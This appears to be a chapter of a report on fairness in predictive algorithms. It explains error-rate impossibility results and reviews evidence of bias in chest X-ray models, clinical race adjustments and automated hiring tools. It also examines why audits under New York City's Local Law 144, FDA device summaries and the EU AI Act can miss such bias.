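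FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, if two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 30% and 10%, and both have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the false positive rate is about 8.6% in the first group (60 of 700) and 2.2% in the second (20 of 900).

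| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 300 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 240 | 80 |
| All flagged | 300 | 100 |
| Healthy but flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Healthy | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 60 / 700 = 8.6% | 20 / 900 = 2.2% |

A hospital could make the false positive rates equal, but only by accepting a lower PPV in one group or missing more ill people in the other. If it flagged healthy people in group B at group A's rate and still found 80 ill people, it would raise 77 false alarms instead of 20, and only 51% of the people it flagged in group B would be ill. If it instead lowered group A's rate to 2.2% and kept the PPV at 0.8, it would find 62 of that group's 300 ill people and miss the other 79%.

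In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the program had had the same PPV and FNR for both, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been

(0.51 / 0.49) / (0.39 / 0.61) ≈ 1.63

times as high. The result depends on the recorded base rates, which unequal policing may distort.

Equal PPVs are not quite the same as calibration. A calibrated score can have a higher PPV in one group if more of the people above the threshold have very high scores. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for calibration itself, without using a threshold. They consider three conditions:

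1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People who are truly negative have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason is short. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. If x is the average score of the negative people and y that of the positive people, then

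(1 − p)x + py = p, so y = 1 − x(1 − p)/p

Suppose a well-calibrated program gives healthy people an average score of 0.1 in both groups. In a group with a base rate of 30%, ill people must then average 0.77. In a group with a base rate of 10%, they must average 0.1, so their average score is no different from that of healthy people. When base rates differ, both averages can match across the groups only if prediction is perfect, with every healthy person scoring 0 and every ill person scoring 1.

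Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to scores that people assign too, so replacing the software with a doctor wouldn't avoid the problem.

The two proofs don't excuse every gap in error rates, however. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* tested a pneumonia detector on 250 men and 250 women with pneumonia, and on equal numbers without it. At the same threshold, the program found 205 of the men's cases and 200 of the women's, a difference well within chance. It also raised false alarms for 73 of the women without pneumonia and 55 of the men. The base rates were equal, so neither proof made that gap necessary.

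### Which measure should count?

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel have made an influential case against equalising error rates. Even if every score is exactly right and the hospital applies the same rule to everyone, the groups' error rates will usually differ, because they depend on how many people in each group have risks just above or just below the threshold. To equalise the rates, the hospital might have to treat people with a 15% risk in one group and refuse people with a 25% risk in the other, which is hard to justify to those refused. Corbett-Davies and Goel don't regard calibration as sufficient either, since a lender or employer could deliberately ignore information that would identify the strongest applicants in a group and still have a calibrated score.

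On the other side, ill people care about their chance of being found. Chouldechova gives a formula for what a gap in error rates costs in sentencing when high-risk defendants receive a longer sentence. The same reasoning works for a hospital where a missed patient waits longer for treatment:

difference in average wait = extra wait if missed × difference in false negative rates

Suppose the false negative rate is 28% in group A and 60% in group B, and a missed patient waits 30 days longer. Ill people in group B then wait an average of 9.6 days longer than those in group A, even though the scores are calibrated.

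The two positions conflict less when the cause of the gap is known. Where the score is equally informative about both groups and only their risks differ, equalising the error rates means making some decisions that go against the evidence about a person's risk, and Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection is strong. Where the score gives the hospital less information about one group, as in the example with equal base rates, the gap suggests a fault that the developer may be able to fix. Unequal error rates are therefore a good reason to investigate, but they aren't enough to determine whether the system is unfair.

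In hiring, the debate is mostly theoretical, because employers don't know their false negative rates. That may partly explain why regulators relied on selection rates instead.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Researchers can study thresholds much more easily in radiology, where large public collections include both images and diagnoses. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used three American collections totalling 707,626 images. They trained programs to recognise a list of diseases and to label images with none of them "no finding". They set one threshold for all patients and counted how often the programs labelled ill patients "no finding".

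In the Boston collection, the only one with information on race and insurance, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, so the program's errors were skewed towards labelling them healthy, rather than just being more frequent.

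The pattern was different in one collection, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the rates were highest among men and people over 80. But the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80, and the NIH's research hospital admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study couldn't distinguish bias in the program from differences in the data. They noted that the groups differ in age and in how common disease is, so a single threshold will produce unequal error rates even if the relationship between image and disease is the same for everyone. In the Stanford collection, CheXpert, 15% of white women under 40 and 21% of Black women under 40 had "no finding", compared with 7% of white women over 40.

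Chouldechova's identity shows how much this could matter. If "no finding" is the label, p is the share of healthy people and the FPR is the underdiagnosis rate. If PPV and FNR were the same for everyone, the underdiagnosis rate for Black women under 40 would be about 1.5 times that for white women under 40 and 3.5 times that for white women over 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that a "no finding" result was more likely to be correct for women and young people, whose illnesses the program also missed more often. They argue that hospitals should still want equal underdiagnosis rates, because a lower rate of disease in a group does not help its members who are ill.

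The second part of the objection concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill but doctors recorded the illness in only 80. A program that found all 100 would appear to raise 20 false alarms, while one that copied the doctors would score perfectly. Errors in the labels could therefore make a fair program look biased or hide the bias in an unfair one. If the test labels are accurate, the training labels should be too, because both come from the same records, but then the program can't have learned to underdiagnose from the doctors' mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude only that this experiment can't show why the rates differ, not that the programs are fair.

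Some of the same researchers then tested how much of the gap these differences explain. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) drew new test sets from the Stanford and Boston collections that balanced race, age and disease rates across groups. This removed only part of the differences in error rates.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to a *foundation model*, a program pre-trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays that developers can adapt to particular tasks. It measured performance as the share of positive images flagged minus the share of negative images wrongly flagged. Compared with the average for all groups, performance was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women for the label "no finding", and 10.7% to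 11.6% lower for Black patients for fluid around the lungs. The gaps were larger than for a program trained directly on the Stanford images. Differences in age or disease rates can't easily explain this result, but faulty labels could.

### A comparison with radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, used better labels for part of their study. They tested CheXzero, a program that learned from X-rays and their written reports without being given a list of diagnoses, and compared it with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images that several other radiologists had labelled.

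The program was about as good as the radiologists overall, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions. But for all three, its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did on average. This comparison is valuable because a program's unequal miss rates matter less if doctors working without it miss cases just as unequally. But it used only 666 images. If they have the same racial mix as the whole Stanford collection, about 36 are of Black patients, and fewer still show any particular disease.

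A larger test used 39,053 Spanish images. The gap in missed cases between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and reached 24 points for multiple nodules. The gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48. Some findings appeared in little more than 100 images, so the largest gaps are the least reliable. But software labelling can't explain the pattern, because doctors labelled these images by hand.

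### Is the fault in the ranking or the threshold?

A program may rank one group's images less accurately than another's, or it may rank both groups' images equally well but give one group higher scores overall. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems in 117 chest X-ray models.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUC | 0 | 0 |
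| Models with a significant race gap in false positives | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false positives per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |

The gaps therefore appeared mostly at the threshold. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients, but raised 13 false alarms per 100 images for Hispanic patients and 28 for white patients. Pre-training on racially balanced images made almost no difference. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but didn't test whether changing it would help.

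The study's evidence on ranking is weaker than the zeros suggest, because the typical race gap in AUC in Boston was 0.06 and the test could usually detect only gaps above about 0.08. Neither hospital had a significant race gap in the share of findings detected, so the evidence for unequal false alarms is stronger than the evidence for unequal misses. The models were also simple classifiers, and no hospital had chosen their thresholds.

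The study also shows that a test can easily mislead. When the researchers pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 models had a significant race gap in AUC, even though none did within either hospital. Nearly all the pooled difference could come from comparing hospitals with different mixes of patients. When the researchers shuffled the race labels but counted each image as a separate patient, about half of the tests for false positives still came out positive.

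For rare findings, much depends on the threshold alone. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept one program's scores unchanged and moved only the thresholds for these findings. Their new rule set them to find as many cases as possible in the worst-off group while keeping at least 5% of alerts correct. An intermediate version required 10%.

| | Rare findings missed | Alerts for rare findings per 100 studies |
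|---|---|---|
| **Vietnamese images** | | |
| Original thresholds | 47.1% | 4.9 |
| At least 10% of alerts correct | 31.3% | 18.2 |
| At least 5% of alerts correct | 26.9% | 38.9 |
| **Boston images** | | |
| Original thresholds | 86.6% | 6.4 |
| At least 10% of alerts correct | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| At least 5% of alerts correct | 74.1% | 19.3 |

(These minimum shares applied to the data used to choose the thresholds, so the results on new images could differ.)

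The scores did not change, so neither did their calibration. In the Vietnamese data, the share of cases missed fell from 50.7% to 15.7% in the worst-off sex and from 63.3% to 13.3% in the worst-off age group. In the Boston data, it fell less in the worst-off racial group, from 94.5% to 88.0%. A hospital might accept 7.1 alerts instead of 6.4 to miss fewer rare diseases, but eight times as many alerts could overwhelm its radiologists.

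The Vietnamese test set had only 56 cases of rare findings, and most of its images lacked a patient's age. The Boston figures rest on 2,889 cases and are much more reliable. On the Vietnamese set, the best-calibrated program that Pham and colleagues tested had an average error of 0.012 but missed 66.5% of rare findings, more than any of the others. Rare findings are such a small part of the data that a program can be well calibrated overall and still miss most of them.

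### Should the program know a patient's race?

If a score is wrong for one group, the developer can sometimes correct it by adding race to the inputs. Doctors used such a correction for kidney function for years and then stopped. They estimate how well the kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample. An equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function, on average, than other people with the same creatinine level.

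A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier. The old equation's race adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, while American patients could generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below. In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Critics of the old equation had argued that an average difference between broad social groups was a poor guide to any individual's body. But a single equation has to compromise between the groups, as in the HbA1c example, and an estimate that is too low can also do harm, for instance if it leads a doctor to withhold a useful drug.

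Adding race had the opposite effect on access to care in a study of bowel cancer. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) used data on 77,836 adults, most of them recruited at community health centres in the southern United States. Of these adults, 69.1% were Black. The researchers built two programs to predict who would develop the disease within ten years. One ignored race, and the other could use it both directly and to interpret a patient's family history.

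A family history of the disease is normally a warning sign, but Black participants were less likely than white participants to report one (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know. Yet they developed the disease slightly more often. After accounting for age, a known family history raised the odds of the disease by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants. If many people don't know that their relatives had the disease, having no recorded family history is less reassuring.

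The program that ignored race treated a blank family history as an equally strong sign of low risk for everyone. It underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. The program that used race was better calibrated for both groups. It also raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, so a clinic that screened that half would reach more Black patients.

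Ranking barely improved, with the AUC rising from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants, and both programs were weak predictors. Better calibration changed who would qualify for screening much more than it improved the program's ability to identify people who would become ill. The researchers also didn't follow anyone who was screened because of the new scores.

The kidney and cancer cases are compatible. Adjusting for race in the kidney case made many Black patients look healthier, which moved them away from care. In the cancer case, it corrected for missing information and so brought more Black patients above the threshold. Zink and colleagues accept that some race adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs. They also warn that adding race may not help if the label is biased, just as adding gender did not help with the laboratory technicians' ratings.

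Telling an existing program a patient's race or sex does not guarantee improvement either. When Yang and colleagues added such details to the text they gave CheXzero, the gaps between groups narrowed for "no finding" and for cloudy areas in the lungs, but not for pneumonia.

Better records would reduce the need for an adjustment in the cancer program, though a separate box for "don't know" would not be enough. Zink and colleagues treated that answer as its own category, but family history still predicted cancer better for white participants. Some people who answered "no" presumably had relatives whose cancer nobody had diagnosed or talked about.

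## Why do biased systems pass their tests and audits?

A hiring program can satisfy the four-fifths rule overall and still fail it badly for one of the jobs it screens for. Suppose a vendor's program screens applicants for two jobs, each with 500 Black and 500 White applicants.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 350 (70%) | 300 (60%) | 0.86 |
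| Second position | 180 (36%) | 300 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 530 (53%) | 600 (60%) | 0.88 |

An auditor who combines the positions gets an impact ratio of 0.88, above the warning threshold of 0.8, although the ratio for the second position is 0.6. The high selection rate for Black applicants in the first position offsets much of the shortfall in the second, but it doesn't help Black applicants for the second. This matters even more if the jobs differ in pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a program that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance.

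Pooling can also raise a false alarm. Suppose 80% of applicants are selected for one position and 20% for another, whatever their race. If 800 of 1,000 White applicants apply for the first position and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 68% for White applicants and 32% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.47, even though each position has the same selection rate for both groups. A similar effect probably explains the pooled X-ray results in the previous section, which showed a race gap that neither hospital had.

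Pooling is one form of evaluation bias. A test can also miss bias because it covers only one step of a longer process.

### One vendor and 1,746 positions

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a real case of bias that pooling had hidden. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants for large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

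Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, who also play the games, from random players in its own database. The model is therefore trained to detect resemblance to current staff. It gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5, on average 58.2% of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues assume that the others are rejected, which is reasonable when a position draws an average of 2,404 applications.

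Pymetrics tested its models for bias. It aims to remove gaps between groups from each model it builds. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that all had been trained under a constraint to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics's own researchers had also compared selection rates across all applications and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues found the same in the pooled data, where the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

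They then tested each position separately, because the guidelines apply to individual jobs. A position counted as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they calculated

z = (higher rate − lower rate) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. If the groups really had equal chances, a gap large enough to give a z of 1.96 would arise about 5% of the time. In the second position of the invented example, z is 7.6. If only 25 people from each group had applied, and the program had selected 15 and 9 of them, the impact ratio would still be 0.6 but z would be 1.7, so the position would not count.

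Hundreds of such tests will produce some false positives even if no position has a real gap. The researchers therefore made the tests stricter with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged positions should be false positives.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
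| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 | 75 | 46 | 17 |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

About a tenth of the positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, but those positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black people. If the models had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group in each affected position, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

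Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. Black women fared worse than race or sex alone would suggest, with 43.8% of their applications going to positions that showed adverse impact against Black women. Part of that difference may come from the method. Splitting people by both race and sex creates more and smaller groups, and the highest selection rate among many small groups tends to be higher than among a few large ones. Each other group's selection rate is divided by that highest rate, so its ratio falls.

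Models that pymetrics had built to avoid adverse impact still showed it in use. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed the models, but one plausible explanation is that the people in the company's tests played the games differently from the people who later applied for the jobs. A model can treat groups equally in a vendor's test sample and still favour one group among the applicants to a particular bank or factory.

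### How far the pymetrics results reach

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers expect this makes their totals too low, because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people gave their race and couldn't count the unidentified applicants to the other positions. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low if people who state their race score differently from those who don't.

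The decisions date from 2018 to 2022 and come from one vendor that uses games. Programs that read CVs, including those built on language models, may behave differently. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city in the data, so an impact ratio below 0.8 would often have had no standing under the law that applied to the employer. Some clients also sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead of two, which the study could not account for.

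Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well people would have done the jobs, so they can't say whether the scores predicted performance or whether an equally useful model with smaller gaps was available. The results would justify investigating those 82 positions but do not establish that any employer broke the law. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

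### Rejection by every employer

The same data allowed the researchers to follow people from one employer to the next. About 534,000 people applied to more than one position. If employers decide independently, and position j selects a share s_j of its applicants, the chance of rejection from all k positions is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If four positions each rejected the average 41.8% of applicants independently, about 3% of the people who applied to all four would be rejected by all of them. In fact, 10% of the people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. The 3% is only a rough guide because positions differ, but the researchers also used each position's actual selection rate and found that, at every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independence predicts. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten.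 That is only about 21 of 522 people, so the figure for four applications, based on 35,712 people, is much more reliable.

Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days. In addition, 42 of its models served more than one employer, and an applicant to two employers that share a model gets the same score twice. Few people in the data did this, so most of the excess must come from different models that weigh the same game results in similar ways.

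An employer's records contain only its own decisions, so it can't tell from them whether other employers reject the same applicants. Ten employers could each have an impact ratio of 1.0 for every group while all rejecting the same people. Pooling their impact ratios would not reveal this, because those people need not share a race or sex.

It is harder to show that the shared vendor is to blame. Suppose that half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and that separate employers, with no software in common, each reject 20% of the strong and 60% of the weak. The overall rejection rate is 40%, so the formula predicts that 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, will fail at all four. The true figure is

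½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.6⁴ ≈ 6.6%

Some applicants would be rejected by every employer because the employers had independently reached the same view of them. The pymetrics data include no measure of ability, so they can't distinguish these rejections from ones caused by an arbitrary preference that all the models share.

Bommasani and colleagues draw a comparison with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to about as often as they would be if the employers decided independently. But Kline and colleagues designed the applicants to be equally appealing apart from traits such as race and sex. With no strong or weak candidates, the employers' decisions would look nearly independent even if they all used similar standards. The comparison is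 therefore weaker evidence than it seems that repeated rejection is peculiar to software from a single vendor.

The researchers also simulated how applying for more jobs would affect an applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and obtained results for 939 people. Every person got recommendations from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to models that had assessed people with overlapping applications, which is more realistic, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of complete rejection below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. A recommendation only means that a recruiter will see the application.

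### Equal totals, unequal steps

Testing the software alone can also miss bias that arises outside it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited an entire job-matching service. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, uses TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, to find candidates for employers. The audit divided this process into seven stages and used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

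| Stage | Who acts | What Barcelona Activa could not check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A vacancy arrives | Employer | Whether the requirements exclude some groups, as it had no procedure for reviewing them |
| 2. An analyst takes the vacancy | Barcelona Activa | How one analyst's decisions compare with another's |
| 3. The analyst chooses filters and keywords | Analyst | Which keywords the analyst used |
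| 4. The platform searches | TalentClue | How the platform matches and ranks people |
| 5. The platform returns profiles | TalentClue | Who was left out |
| 6. The analyst makes a shortlist | Analyst | Why the analyst chose or rejected each person |
| 7. Interviews and hiring | Employer | What happened to most shortlisted people |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates were less even.

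| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for the worst-paid and part-time jobs and worse for the others. (Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three pay bands, so the pay figures presumably omit many vacancies with no recorded salary.) The process also matched women to vacancies whose minimum pay was, on average, €1,147 lower than for men's matches. Sector differences can't fully explain this gap, because women's matches paid less in 15 of the 20 sectors.

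Among people aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women, the widest relative gap of any age group. People over 55 did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. A test that compares the groups in a dataset can't detect a group missing from it, so the auditor discovered their absence only by comparing the data with the city's labour-force survey.

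Galdón-Clavell concludes that the service would have passed an audit of overall selection rates, but the evidence for overall parity is weaker than that implies. Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist, so its record of who was hired is incomplete, and nobody can say whether employers made up for the earlier gaps or failed to report outcomes. An auditor who looked at overall shortlisting rates instead of hiring rates might also have noticed a problem.

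The cause of the gaps is unknown. Barcelona Activa was responsible for the shortlisting process, but TalentClue did not show the agency or the auditor its matching rules, the weight it gives to each piece of information, or the results of any fairness tests. The platform's search page lets the agency's analysts filter by sex and age, but there is no record of whether they did. The data also lacks candidates' qualifications and experience. Differences in these could explain some of the shortlisting gap, as could the platform's ranking or the analysts' choices.

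An audit's result also depends on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, shortlisting rates in general fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would by itself have halved the gap, to about 3.3 points, so only the rest of the narrowing reflects an improvement in women's relative position. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring to supplement periodic audits. She has a commercial interest in that advice as the head of Eticas, an auditing firm, but a single audit would have found a much larger gap in 2017 than in 2022.

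### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law doesn't require analysis by age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, though it might breach others.

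In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audits, about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

Those low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Two employers can therefore use the same program, and one may need an audit while the other doesn't. Each employer makes that judgment itself, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided that it didn't apply, or uses no such software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

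Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could provoke a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. If employers with bad results tend to keep them private, the published audits will make the tools in general use look less biased than they are, and researchers cannot measure by how much.

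Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed, which often belongs to the vendor, while the law places its duties on the employer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also largely leave auditors to decide how to gain access to a program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

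Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, reports that the city agency responsible has more money and staff, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the agency is also interested in pricing, subscriptions and customer-service chatbots, and a stricter agency would still have to apply a law that lets employers decide whether their software is covered.

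### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find under the law. By November 2024 they had 116, published in 44 reports by 31 organisations. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have disappeared if the researchers had not saved copies.

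In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that 96% of the impact ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because a single audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 of them and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

This treats the ratios as independent, which they aren't, but it shows how much the result depends on whether one counts ratios or audits. All the low ratios in Gerchick's collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

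Even a good ratio may say little, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. If a program selected a known number of people from a group, and x applicants gave no race, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

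Suppose an audit reports that a tool selected 50 of 100 Black applicants and 55% of White applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.91, and that another 60 applicants gave no race. Black applicants' true selection rate could be anywhere from 31%, if all 60 were Black and the tool rejected them, to 69%, if all 60 were Black and the tool selected them. If White applicants' rate stays the same, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.25.

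Among the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate such limits, 70% had a lower limit below 0.8, so the audits can't rule out that the true ratios were that low. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is a better guide to how often missing data might hide a problem.

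Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows an auditor to use "test data" if there is too little historical data for a statistically meaningful audit, and 16% of the reports did so. In some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so each group will get about the same average even if the tool is biased against real applicants. This is an extreme case of evaluation bias, because the result contains no information about the tool.

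Audits based on real applicants often combined data from several employers, which the law also permits, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found several companies' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that shared many figures and probably came from the same analysis. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own worked example appears to merge all of a vendor's data, across employers and positions, before calculating the ratios. An auditor who followed that example with the pymetrics data would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed all 82 positions.

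For hiring tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, New York City's Local Law 144 has the auditor find the median score of all applicants and compare the share of each group that scores above it. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the employer interviews the 200 people with the highest scores. If 500 men and 500 women score above the median, the audit finds no disparity, even if all 200 people interviewed are men.

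| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Among the top 200 | 150 | 50 | 0.33 |

The official ratio is perfect, yet a man is three times as likely as a woman to get an interview. The problem is worst for popular jobs, where the actual threshold is far above the median. An auditor could avoid this problem by calculating the ratio at the threshold each employer uses, but a vendor's pooled data may cover employers with many different thresholds. Filippi and colleagues, who make this criticism, work for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits.

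### Tests of diagnostic devices

Before a diagnostic program goes on sale in the United States, the FDA usually reviews evidence that it works. The public can seldom see whether it works equally well for different groups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the published documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages. A manufacturer may have given the FDA details that the published summary leaves out, so these figures are better evidence of what a hospital can find out before buying a device than of what the manufacturer tested. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers assess and report performance for subgroups such as race, sex and age, but FDA guidance is not binding.

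Reporting a result for each group is not enough if the groups are small. Suppose a test includes 300 patients with a disease, of whom 15 are Black, and the program misses 2 of the 15. The measured underdiagnosis rate is 13%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. If the program misses 10% of the other patients, the test can't show whether Black patients fare better, worse or the same. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" may therefore mean only that the test was too small to detect one. To learn more, the manufacturer would have to recruit extra patients from the smaller groups, which takes time and money.

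### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes more demands on testing than either American system. It classes software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the people and place the system is meant for, and the provider (the Act's term for the developer) must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Article 9 requires testing against measures and thresholds the provider set in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.

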